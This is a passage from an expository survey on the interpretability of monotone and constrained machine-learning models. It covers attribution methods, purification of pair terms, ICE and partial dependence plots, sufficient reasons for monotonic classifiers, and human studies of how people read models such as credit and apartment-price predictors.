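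They recommend running the model on many nearby inputs instead. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing ten inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the model's slope is at most 1. About 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The slope limit makes this possible, but it does not make the attributions reliable, because the impossibility theorem still holds for functions with limited slopes.

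If the model were non-decreasing in all ten inputs, two runs would be enough to bound its output, one with every input at the bottom of its range and one with every input at the top. But these two runs reveal little about how the output varies between those extremes, so whether a view is suitable depends on the question as well as the function class.

### When an explanation rules something out

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) includes this dependence on the function class in its definition of an informative explanation. Before seeing an explanation, a person knows the class and the model's prediction for one case, which leaves a set of functions that the model could be. The explanation is informative if the functions in this set that also fit the explanation form a less complex set, where complexity is measured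 by how well a set's functions can match random labels.

For linear functions, the slope at one point is as informative as possible, because the slope and the prediction there determine the whole function. If the class also allows steep wiggles around each line that are too small to see on a graph, the slope at a point may reflect only a wiggle. The slope is then no longer informative, even though every function in the class is still almost a straight line.

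SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth when the complexity measure uses enough data points, but not for trees of unlimited depth. It is also uninformative for additive models whose component curves are trees of unlimited depth, even though it returns the exact height of each curve at the applicant's value, relative to the curve's average. If a curve can jump anywhere, a reader can't infer its height at one point from its height at another, but a graph of the entire curve would show both. If the curve had to be non-decreasing, its height at one point would at least be a minimum for its height at every point to the right.

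An explanation can also be uninformative because the class is too small. Reporting the slope adds nothing if every function in the class has the same slope, and neither does reporting the location of the highest output if the function is known to be increasing. Günther and colleagues conclude that a developer who explains single predictions should also either disclose something about the model, such as a limit on its depth, or guarantee that the explanation changes little within a stated distance of the case. Otherwise, they argue, the explanations would hardly satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act.

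### Rankings that change with retraining

People often use attributions to rank inputs by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show that correlated inputs make it impossible for such a ranking to have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, so an input ranks higher whenever the model's attribution for it is larger.
- It is stable, so retraining the model does not change it.
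- It is complete, so it puts every pair of inputs in order. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.)

To prove this, suppose inputs j and k are so similar that some training runs produce models that rely more on j and others produce models that rely more on k. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say j. A stable ranking then puts j first for every run, so it is not faithful to the models that rely more on k.

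Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses both annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Across 20 models that differ only in their random seeds, each input might rank first in importance about half the time, so the main reason on a refusal notice could depend on the seed. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%.

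Monotonicity constraints do not determine how a model divides weight between duplicate inputs. If a lender has two identical columns for missed payments and constrains both, the weights 0.4 and 0 satisfy the constraints, and so do 0 and 0.4. Both models respect the required direction of each effect, but they rank the columns in opposite orders. A rule that one input must always count for at least as much as the other, like the pairwise constraints that Chen and Ye studied, could fix the ranking, but someone would have to justify that rule.

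Caraker and colleagues instead give up completeness. They train at least 25 models, average the attributions and report a tie where the inputs are interchangeable, which they say reduces reversals to below 1%. This is a sensible way to describe what a type of model tends to learn from a dataset. It is less suitable for explaining a single refusal, because the lender used one particular model, which may have relied entirely on one of the tied inputs.

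### Views as translations

The definition that Barbiero and colleagues propose, based on translating between a model and its user, makes the view part of what interpretability means. If m is the model and h is the user's own reasoning, it requires that, for every input x,

translate(m(x)) = h(translate(x)).

In the digit example, the picture lets a person compare shapes instead of adding up 784 products. They can compare a new image with the blue ring and reasonably guess whether the score will be high, though not its exact value. Barbiero and colleagues allow for such cases by treating interpretability as a matter of degree. If the two sides of the equation agree for only some inputs, the model is partially interpretable.

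The definition also implies that any function is interpretable in principle, because some translation and some way of reasoning would make the two sides agree. However, a particular user may be unable to follow that reasoning or to check that it always works. A constraint on the function class can help with both.

Some translations fail because they discard a distinction that matters, such as by turning both 0 and 1 into "yes". Other failures are harder to detect. If a translation swaps the names of two internal features and the user's reasoning swaps them back, every final answer can be correct even though the user misunderstands what each feature represents. Correct predictions alone therefore do not show that a view has the right labels.

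Two papers develop this approach. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) restates the agreement between model and user as a symmetry. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes bounded reasoning one of its three requirements, because people can only follow a limited amount of reasoning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that the symmetry account does not explain how breaking a symmetry leads to actual failures. It also warns of a streetlight effect, in which people study easily understood structures and overlook others that affect the model's behaviour.

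### Transparent models that still need processing

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, similarly argue on practical grounds that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for people to understand a model. A decision tree with thousands of leaves is fully transparent but too large for anyone to understand as a whole. An algorithm can make it useful by extracting the rule that applies to a particular patient, or by comparing two neighbouring leaves to find a small change that would alter the prediction.

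This processing happens after training, as post hoc explanation does, but Sokol and Vogt say the important question is where the information comes from. A rule copied from the tree is true of the tree no matter when someone extracts it, while a separate model that imitates the tree may misrepresent it. A plot of the model's own output as one input varies is also accurate, even for a model that nobody can read, but it describes only one case.

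Processing can't help if the inputs are meaningless. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a linear model with few inputs, each a number produced by another system with no clear interpretation. The function class is simple, but a bar chart of the model's weights would have meaningless labels.

### The argument and its weak points

Together, these results support the following argument.

1. To understand a model, a person must be able to work out things about it that nobody has told them, such as its output for a new case.
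2. People encounter a model only through some view, and for most models, any view they can take in shows only part of what the model does.
3. To get from that part to the rest, they need to know something about the function class. Otherwise, models with the same view could behave differently everywhere else.
4. Knowing the class is not enough either, because it usually contains many models that behave differently.
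5. So people need both a restricted class and a view that shows what the class leaves open.

The scholarship models from earlier illustrate premise 4, since both were monotone but gave an applicant with middling marks very different scores. The theorems support premise 3, but only in the worst case. Training does not pick functions at random from a class, so the models it produces may be better behaved than the worst functions in that class. The success of plain slopes on some tabular data suggests that this sometimes happens, but someone relying on it would still need evidence that it happened for their model.

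Premise 1 can also be disputed. A regulator may care only that a lender's score never falls as income rises, and a proof of monotonicity is enough to establish that without a graph. The argument applies to people who want to know more about a model's behavior than the property its designers guaranteed.

A more common objection, to premise 2, is that people can read a small enough model directly, so they don't need a separate view. Sokol and Vogt agree that a person with some technical training and knowledge of the subject can grasp a shallow tree or a short linear formula as a whole.

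An equation or a printed tree is itself a view. The same tree could appear as a diagram, a list of rules or a table of every possible case, and people may draw different conclusions from each. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which a complete and accurate diagram of a tree still misled people. They tended to choose the input at the top as the most important, which is not necessarily correct.

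The substantive claim is that a constrained model needs a view that suits both the model and the reader. Saying only that it needs some view would be trivial if anything a person can look at counts as one. For example, a list of 784 weights is a complete view of the digit classifier, but not a suitable one. The choice of view matters less for smaller models. With a scorecard of three yes-or-no questions, a person can try all eight combinations of answers, however the scorecard is laid out.

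## Which views suit which constrained models?

The table below matches classes of constrained models with suitable views and lists what each view can hide.

| Function class | View | What it shows exactly | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | A curve for each input | The whole model | Very different curves that fit the data equally well |
| Additive with pair terms | Curves and heatmaps | The whole model | That the split between curves and heatmaps is partly arbitrary |
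| Small lattice | A table of outputs | The output at each grid point | That some grid points describe impossible cases |
| Monotone with interactions | A curve for each case | That case's output as one input varies | Changes in several inputs at once |
| Monotone with interactions | The average of those curves | The average output | Differences between cases |
| Monotone with interactions | A number for each input | Shares of one prediction | The effect of a small change |
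| Classifier monotone in every input | A short list of inputs | A guarantee for one prediction | How close the case is to a different result |

### Component curves

An additive model without pair terms consists entirely of its component curves and one constant. A person can score a case by reading the height of each curve at that case's value and adding the heights to the constant.

The height of a curve means nothing by itself, however. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income and 20 for savings. Raising the whole income curve by 100 and lowering the whole savings curve by 100 changes those scores to 130 and −80, but no applicant's total changes. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, call this the most obvious of several ambiguities in these models.

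The usual remedy is to centre each curve by shifting it so that its average over the training data is zero, and adding the difference to the constant. A height of 15 then means 15 points more than applicants get on average for that input. Centring on a different group of applicants would move the whole curve up or down, so only differences between two points on the same curve don't depend on the group.

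#### Pair terms

Pair terms create a harder problem, because part of an effect can move between a pair term and the component curves. Suppose a risk score is 0 for applicants with neither a missed payment nor high debt, 1 for those with one of these problems, and 3 for those with both. Here are three ways to write that model:

| Version | Constant | Missed payment | High debt | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
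| A | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 if both |
| B | 0 | +2 | +2 | −1 if either or both |
| C | 1.25 | +0.75 if yes, −0.75 if no | +0.75 if yes, −0.75 if no | +0.25 if the answers match, −0.25 if they differ |

Versions A and B give identical scores, but someone reading version A would conclude that the two problems make each other worse, while someone reading version B would conclude that they overlap, so that having both is less bad than the sum of the two.

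*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes always using version C. Its method, purification, subtracts each row's average from the pair table and adds it to one component curve, then does the same with the columns and the other curve. It repeats this until every row and column averages zero. The pair table then holds only the part that no sum of single-input curves could reproduce. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) purifies boosted trees this way, then plots the single-input effects as lines and the pair terms as heatmaps.

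Purification can turn a rising curve into a flat one. In the earlier example of the score x₁ − 2x₁x₂, the component curve for x₁ is a rising straight line. If x₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of x₁, the purified curve is flat because the score's slope in x₁, 1 − 2x₂, averages to zero.

Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees with two levels of splits to predict California house prices. Before purification, the heatmap of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. In a model of reoffending, purification reversed the sign of many single-input effects. Purification changes explainable boosting machines less, because they fit the single-input curves before the pair terms.

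The averages also depend on how common each combination is. Version C gives all four groups of applicants equal weight, so a missed payment adds 1.5 points. If 70% of applicants have neither problem and each of the other groups makes up 10%, a missed payment adds 1.36 points after purification. A published set of purified curves should therefore state which population it uses.

#### Correlated inputs

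Centring and purification determine how to write a given function, but when inputs are correlated, different functions may fit the data equally well. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) uses "concurvity" for cases where some set of curves, not all flat, adds up to zero for every training example. Adding those curves to a model changes the model's own curves without changing its fit to the training data.

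Zhang and colleagues fitted neural additive models, in which each curve is a small neural network, to artificial data with seven inputs. Only the first, fifth and sixth inputs affected the outcome directly, and the fifth was almost exactly the square of the third. A model using the three direct inputs had an error of 0.528. Replacing the fifth input with the third raised the error only to 0.539, so a modeller who didn't know how the data were generated would have little reason to prefer the model with the direct inputs.

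Monotonicity reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it. Suppose two identical columns should together add 0.4 to a score for each missed payment. Without constraints, weights of 5 and −4.6 fit as well as 0.2 and 0.2. If both weights must be non-negative, each lies between 0 and 0.4, so neither curve can show an effect larger than the total or in the opposite direction.

Another option is to penalise correlation between the fitted curves. Zhang and colleagues point out that if two inputs are identical, such a model uses only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. They prefer to show experts several models of similar accuracy.

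### Tables of outputs

A lattice's parameters are its outputs at the grid points, so a small one can be printed and read directly. This invented lattice predicts the value of a used car:

| Age | 0 km | 200,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| New | $20,000 | $9,000 |
| Ten years | $10,000 | $3,000 |

A reader can confirm that the predicted value never rises with age or distance by comparing neighbouring entries. The table also shows an interaction, since 200,000 km lowers the predicted value of a new car by $11,000 but that of an old one by $7,000. Gupta and colleagues note that a modeller who retrains on new data can compare the old and new tables entry by entry to see what changed. They also warn that smoother kinds of interpolation, which can be slightly more accurate, would spoil this view because an entry would no longer affect only nearby predictions.

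The $9,000 entry is for a new car that has already travelled 200,000 km. Nobody sells such a car, so the entry is not an estimate of any real price. Training set it to $9,000 because that value helps to give good predictions for cars further inside the table. With more inputs, more of the corners combine extreme values that never occur together.

The reader also needs the calibrators, the curves that convert each input to a position in the table, because the halfway point might be 50,000 km instead of 100,000. The table is only readable with a handful of inputs. Splitting a large lattice into a sum of small ones makes each table readable but brings back the ambiguity of pair terms, because when two tables share an input, part of its effect can be moved from one to the other without changing the model's predictions.

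### Curves for individual cases, and their average

Many monotone models, such as boosted trees and most of the neural networks described earlier, are too large to print and have interactions that component curves cannot show. A person can still plot how the output changes with one input.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves for this. To draw one, the modeller takes a single case, varies one input across its range, keeps the other inputs at that case's values, and plots the model's output. A dataset of N cases gives N curves. Their average is the older partial dependence plot, which Friedman proposed in 2001:

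PD(x_j) = (1/N) Σ f(x_j, other inputs of case i).

An ICE curve shows how a model's prediction changes as one input varies and the rest stay fixed. Monotonicity is defined by the same kind of change, so if the model is non-decreasing in an input, every ICE curve for that input is non-decreasing too. So is the partial dependence curve, which is the average of the ICE curves. However, a rising partial dependence curve does not show that the model is monotone, because some of the ICE curves in the average may fall.

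Goldstein and colleagues show that the average can badly mislead when a model is not monotone. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose with x₂ at a slope of 5 if x₃ was at least zero, and fell at the same slope otherwise. Boosted trees learned this pattern, but the partial dependence plot for x₂ was almost flat, as if x₂ did not matter, while the ICE curves formed a clear cross. In a random forest trained on Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of homes was also nearly flat, although predicted prices rose with age in some neighbourhoods and fell in others.

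Monotonicity rules out this kind of cancellation. If no curve can fall, the average is flat over a range only if every curve is flat there. So a flat partial dependence plot is much more informative for a monotone model than for a flexible one.

The average can still hide how much the effect varies between cases. Take the two scholarship models from earlier. Model A averages the grade and the test result, while model B gives half a point once they add up to 1 and a full point if they add up to 2. Here is what five applicants gain when their grade rises from 0.4 to 0.6:

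| Test result | Gain in model A | Gain in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If test results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both partial dependence plots are straight lines with a slope of 0.5, and they are identical after centring. But the ICE curves are parallel lines in model A, while in model B almost every curve is flat except for one jump, at a grade that depends on the applicant's test result.

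An additive model without pair terms always produces parallel ICE curves, because the other inputs only shift the curve up or down. Its partial dependence plot is the component curve plus a constant, so averaging the ICE curves loses nothing. To make it easier to see where curves are not parallel, Goldstein and colleagues suggest starting them all from the same height or plotting their slopes.

Both views can include impossible cases. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), which uses these plots to study inflation, notes that partial dependence assumes uncorrelated inputs. In the used-car example, the plot for distance would include new cars with 200,000 km. The monotonicity guarantee still applies to these cars, but no data support the predicted values.

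ICE curves also don't show the kind of reversal that occurred when the lender's data had two copies of the same column. With the score 0.2x₁ − 0.6x₂, every applicant's ICE curve for x₁ rises, but one more missed payment raises both inputs and so lowers the score. A two-way plot, which varies both inputs, would show the score falling along the diagonal where the two counts are equal.

### Which attributions respect monotonicity?

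Even when attributions cannot reveal the effect of a small change, a reader might expect them to agree with the model's known constraints. In *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, Chen (2023) tested this expectation for two methods that compare a case with a baseline, such as a borrower with no late payments.

Baseline Shapley is a form of SHAP with a single comparison case, the baseline. It switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages each input's effect over every possible order. Integrated Gradients instead averages slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the actual inputs (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

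| If the model has the matching kind of monotonicity | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| An input above its baseline never gets a negative number | Yes | Yes |
| Raising an input never lowers its number | Yes | No |
| The more important of two equal inputs gets at least as much (weak pairwise) | Yes | Yes |
| The more important input always gets at least as much per unit (strong pairwise) | No | Yes |

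Chen proves the third row for a baseline of zero. If the two inputs start from different baselines, both methods can fail it.

For the second row, Chen borrows the function x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂), with a baseline of zero. Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 while x₂ stays at 1 increases the output from 0.5 to 0.75. Baseline Shapley raises the attribution to x₁ from 0.25 to 0.375, but Integrated Gradients lowers it from 0.25 to about 0.19. Integrated Gradients lowers it because raising x₁ changes the straight path from the baseline to the input, and x₁ has less influence along the new path.

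The failure of baseline Shapley matters more to lenders. Chen's example is log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ could count long payment delays and x₂ short ones. A long delay always adds more than a short one would, but each further delay adds less. For a borrower with four long delays and one short one, baseline Shapley assigns 2.7 to the long delays and 1.3 to the short one. Each long delay therefore gets only about 0.7, so the borrower could conclude that short delays are worse. This happens because half of the orderings add the short delay first, when the record is empty and any delay has a large effect. Integrated Gradients assigns 3.2 to the long delays and 0.7 to the short one, so each long delay gets 0.8, correctly more than the short one.

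Integrated Gradients can therefore be used to detect violations of strong pairwise monotonicity, because if its attributions violate the property, the model must too. Chen found such a violation in an ordinary neural network trained on credit data. For the same borrower, one more delay of 30 to 59 days lowered the predicted probability of default by 0.015, which also violates ordinary monotonicity. Baseline Shapley did not reveal the violation, because its attribution for that input went up.

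*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) measures how often attributions follow the expected direction in home valuation, and takes a high rate as a sign that the model has learned sensible patterns. Chen's example shows that this is weak evidence, because attributions can follow the expected direction even when the model does not. Chen recommends starting with a monotone model instead.

Attributions can also depend on how a lender records the same facts, such as whether it stores the numbers of short and long delays or the total number and the number of long ones. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, show that this choice can change the combined baseline Shapley value of the two delay inputs. In one of their examples, which uses deliberately extreme numbers, the delays' share of the prediction rises from a half to two thirds. Two alternatives each give the same share for both ways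 of recording the delays, but they disagree on how large it is. Treating the delays as a single group from the start gives a half, while Integrated Gradients gives 80%.

### Inputs that guarantee a prediction

Many people affected by a decision want a reason more than a set of shares. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take, and from which no input can be removed without losing that guarantee. A contrastive reason is a set of inputs that could change the prediction if their values changed and the others stayed fixed. It also contains no input that could be removed without losing this property. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes the first as answering what is enough to justify a prediction, and the second what must change to flip it.

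Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, give a fast way to find both kinds of reason for any classifier that is monotone in every input. Their example is a model that grades students from four marks, each between 0 and 10:

score = max(0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, project).

The minimum score is 9 for an A, 7 for a B, 5 for a C, 4 for a D and 2 for an E, and anything lower is an F. A student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 0 for the optional project has a score of 9.5 and gets an A.

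The algorithm checks one input at a time to determine whether it can be left free. It runs the model twice, once with every free input at its lowest value and once with every free input at its highest. If the two grades match, the input stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes the input at the student's actual mark and adds it to the reason.

| Input tested | Lowest case (quiz, exam, homework, project) | Grade | Highest case | Grade | Decision |
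|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0, 10, 5, 0 | C | 10, 10, 5, 0 | A | Keep in the reason |
| Exam | 10, 0, 5, 0 | E | 10, 10, 5, 0 | A | Keep in the reason |
| Homework | 10, 10, 0, 0 | A | 10, 10, 10, 0 | A | Leave free |
| Project | 10, 10, 0, 0 | A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | A | Leave free |

The sufficient reason is therefore the quiz and the exam. Any student with 10 in both gets an A, regardless of homework and the project.

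Two evaluations are enough because every combination of the free marks lies between the lowest case and the highest. In a monotone model, the grade for any combination must then lie between the grades for those two cases, so if both are A, all the others are too. One pass through the inputs is also enough. Freeing more inputs can only widen the gap between the two cases, so an input that the algorithm had to keep early on would still be needed later.

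For an arbitrary classifier, the predictions in the two extreme cases don't guarantee the predictions in the cases between them. With 20 free yes-or-no inputs there are over a million combinations, and a single one with a different prediction would invalidate the reason. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) reports that checking whether a set of inputs is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every classifier. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) lists other families besides monotonic classifiers for which finding one reason is easy, including decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers.

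#### Several reasons for one result

A prediction can have more than one sufficient reason. If the same student also had 10 for the project, testing the inputs in the order above would leave only the project in the reason. Testing the project first would leave the quiz and the exam instead. Both reasons are correct, and the order of testing decides which one the student sees. Listing all the sufficient reasons for a prediction can be hard even for a monotone model, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

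To find a contrastive reason, the algorithm instead starts with every input free and fixes them one at a time, as long as the lowest and highest cases still get different grades. For the original student, it fixes the quiz, homework and project, and leaves the exam free. The student could therefore lose the A if only the exam mark changed. If the algorithm had tested the exam first, it would have given the quiz as the contrastive reason.

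A contrastive reason does not include how large a change is needed, but in a monotone model this is easy to find by binary search. Here the student keeps the A as long as the exam mark stays above about 9.2. The same method could show a refused borrower how far a debt would have to fall.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their method with Anchor, a popular explainer that searches for a rule that holds for most sampled cases. On a bankruptcy dataset with a monotone decision tree, Anchor ran the classifier an average of 1,217 times per case, compared with 24 for the new method. The two methods gave explanations of about the same length, but for 64% of the cases, Anchor's rule also covered inputs for which the model made a different prediction. This happened for 19% of the cases on a diabetes dataset with a different model.

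#### Partial monotonicity and dependent inputs

The method requires monotonicity in every input, but most applications constrain only some inputs. Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants between 40 and 50, other things equal, and approves everyone else. The decision is the same at the lowest and highest ages, so the algorithm would wrongly treat age as irrelevant for a 30-year-old.

One remedy is to keep every unconstrained input in the reason. With those inputs fixed, the model is monotone in the rest, and two evaluations are again enough. The reason is always valid but may be longer than necessary. If an unconstrained input has only a few values, such as the day of the week, the algorithm can test each value, but the number of combinations multiplies when there are several such inputs. Marques-Silva and colleagues conjecture that fast explanations require full monotonicity, and leave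 partial monotonicity to future work.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the smallest sufficient reason can be easy to find for additive models. For an approved applicant, a free input lowers the score most at the lowest point of its curve. Fixing the inputs that are furthest above their lowest points, until the rest cannot pull the score below the threshold, gives the smallest sufficient reason. This is fast when the lowest points are easy to find, as they are for splines, but hard when each curve is a neural network and the inputs vary continuously. Making such a curve monotone removes the difficulty, because its lowest point is then at one end.

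Dependent inputs cause problems for all these methods. If the algorithm treats the inputs as independent, it may keep an input only to exclude cases that cannot occur. If it considers only possible cases, it may give reasons based on inputs the model ignores. Suppose a model approves everyone with no missed payments and ignores all other inputs. People who have never borrowed cannot have missed a payment, so "has never borrowed" would count as a sufficient reason for approval. Cooper and Amgoud call such reasons superfluous and show that there can be exponentially many of them. They discard any reason that applies only to a subset of the cases covered by another, which would leave "no missed payments", but this makes reasons much harder to compute.

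## Do people understand constrained models better?

A component curve can describe a model perfectly and still mean little to the person looking at it. Only experiments can show whether people understand such views, and *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest set. In its four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

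The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and all eight facts about each. The rounded predictions were the same across groups for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. These steps allowed three separate tests.

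People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's output most accurately. Those who saw the eight-input formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula, though this comparison was not planned in advance.

Having a model helped people decide, but on ordinary apartments they would have done better still by copying its predictions. People who saw the short formula strayed from the predictions about as far as people who had the eight-input model and saw no formula.

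**Detecting mistakes.** One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the model's formula corrected the prediction less than people who did not.

The later experiments looked for the cause of the last result.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of seeing a formula on correcting the mistake |
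|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the country | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Harmful without the warning, no clear effect with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload makes people who are concentrating on a formula overlook an unusual apartment. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, since a one-line warning removed the harm.

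The model's mistake follows from its function class. A linear model cannot make a third bathroom worth less in a one-bedroom apartment, so anyone who thinks about the formula can predict where it will fail. The researchers used the formula this way to design a case the model would get wrong, but the formula did not help participants who were pricing one apartment after another.

All these models were linear, and therefore monotone in every input, so the experiments did not test the effect of monotonicity. However, the eight-input model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, because that number overlaps with the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the negative weight for an error and trusted the model less.

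### Why one test cannot stand in for another

People only need to know the model to predict its output, but to detect a mistake they also need to know about the world and have a reason to compare the two. Someone who has memorised that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom can predict its price for the unusual apartment without considering whether that price is realistic.

Being able to predict the model's price may even have hurt people in the first two experiments. People with the short formula correctly guessed that the model would give a high price, and may then have stayed close to that guess. People without a formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout. Their guesses were below the model's price but closer to a sensible one. This can't fully explain the harm, because it remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step.

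People who catch a model's serious mistakes can also make less accurate decisions overall than people who catch none. Suppose a model is wrong by $100,000 on 95 apartments and by $800,000 on the other five. Someone who always copies the model catches no mistakes and has an average error of $135,000. Someone else cuts the five large errors to $200,000 each, but second-guesses the model everywhere and is wrong by $150,000 on the rest. That person catches every serious mistake but has an average error of $152,500.

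Many studies measure only how well people predict a model's output, partly because this is easy to score. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations of an AI system's decisions and then predicted which of two classes it would choose in 20 test cases, so guessing would get about half right. The paper calls this ability a minimal requirement and acknowledges that it may not carry over to how well people and AI perform together. It may not even be required for detecting mistakes, since the people who best corrected the apartment price were worse at predicting the model.

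### Formulas and component curves

Size also affects how well people can predict the output of other models. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run a model by hand and to work out how its prediction would change after a small change to the input. Accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations rose. A monotonicity guarantee might help with the second task, because it shows the direction of the change without any arithmetic.

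When a classifier converts its score into a probability, even skilled readers can fail to work out how much a change in an input changes that probability. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a published weight of 1.61, which multiplies the odds by five for each unit of the input. One more unit raises a 10% risk to 35.7% and a 25% risk to 62.5%.

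Their remedy replaces the S-shaped conversion with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. The same weight then adds 31 percentage points to anyone's risk, up to the limit of 100%. In a study, 36 participants could not reliably reproduce small models with the S-shaped conversion from their weights, but did much better with the straight-line version. On eight credit and bankruptcy datasets, the change lowered the AUC of one type of monotone additive model by about 0.003 and reduced the accuracy of the probabilities somewhat more. Both versions move in the same direction when an input rises, so the improvement came entirely from making the size of an effect easier to read.

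There is indirect evidence that monotone curves take less effort to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) had 57 people rate the mental effort that component curves demanded, using 144 curves in all. The number of peaks and troughs explained 86.4% of the variation in the ratings. A monotone curve has none, so it has the lowest predicted effort. The prediction depends on the logarithm of one plus the number of peaks and troughs, so the first one adds as much effort as the next two together.

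This finding concerns how hard a curve feels. The plots had no labels, so participants had no expectations that a curve could violate. A monotone staircase with fifty steps counts as having no turns, but few people would call it simple.

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) showed twelve hospital doctors a ten-minute video and then eight graphs from a model that predicts deaths among intensive care patients. Four graphs were labelled curves and four were heatmaps of pair terms. Half of the graphs agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

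The doctors read values off the graphs correctly 91% of the time. When asked whether statements about the graphs were true, such as that risk is lowest at around 20 breaths per minute, they were right 83% of the time. Their median answer was that they felt "certain" they understood a graph, even though they misjudged about one statement in six.

But when asked whether each graph should stay in the model, the doctors agreed no more often than chance would produce (0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors had different standards. Some kept most graphs and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge. The doctors read the graphs that contradicted medicine about as well as the others, so a curve that goes the wrong way is not necessarily harder to read, but it is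 difficult to decide what to do about it.

Even data scientists can miss most defects. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave eleven of them a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, and built six common problems into the task. Six participants had an additive model with its component curves, and five had SHAP plots of a LightGBM model. On average, the eleven noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

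One problem imitated careless handling of missing data. The researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, which produced a spike in predictions at 38. Only four of the eleven participants questioned the spike. One who was shown component curves noticed it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a survey of 197 data scientists, those shown component curves answered questions about the plots more accurately than those shown SHAP plots, and reported less mental effort. The two groups also had different models, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the plots from the effect of the models. About two thirds of all respondents rated their model as ready for deployment, although roughly half of them had seen charts with deliberately scrambled input names.

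### Has anyone isolated monotonicity?

*Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) comes closest to answering this question. Its models learned to detect early dementia from memory tests, age, sex and education. Each model was a decision list, a short series of if-then rules that a doctor checks in order. Without constraints, the lists often treated wrong answers as a sign of health. One classed patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

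The constrained version allowed only tests that pointed in the expected direction. This makes the whole list monotone, because a worse result can only stop a patient from meeting the conditions for "normal" or help the patient meet those for "impaired". Two neurologists then rated how willing they would be to follow each list, seeing 16 of each kind on identical sheets of paper and in random order.

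| | No constraints | Monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Tests per list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Tests in the wrong direction, per list | 2.13 | 0 |
| First neurologist's average rating (0 to 10) | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Second neurologist's average rating (0 to 10) | 0.25 | 2.38 |

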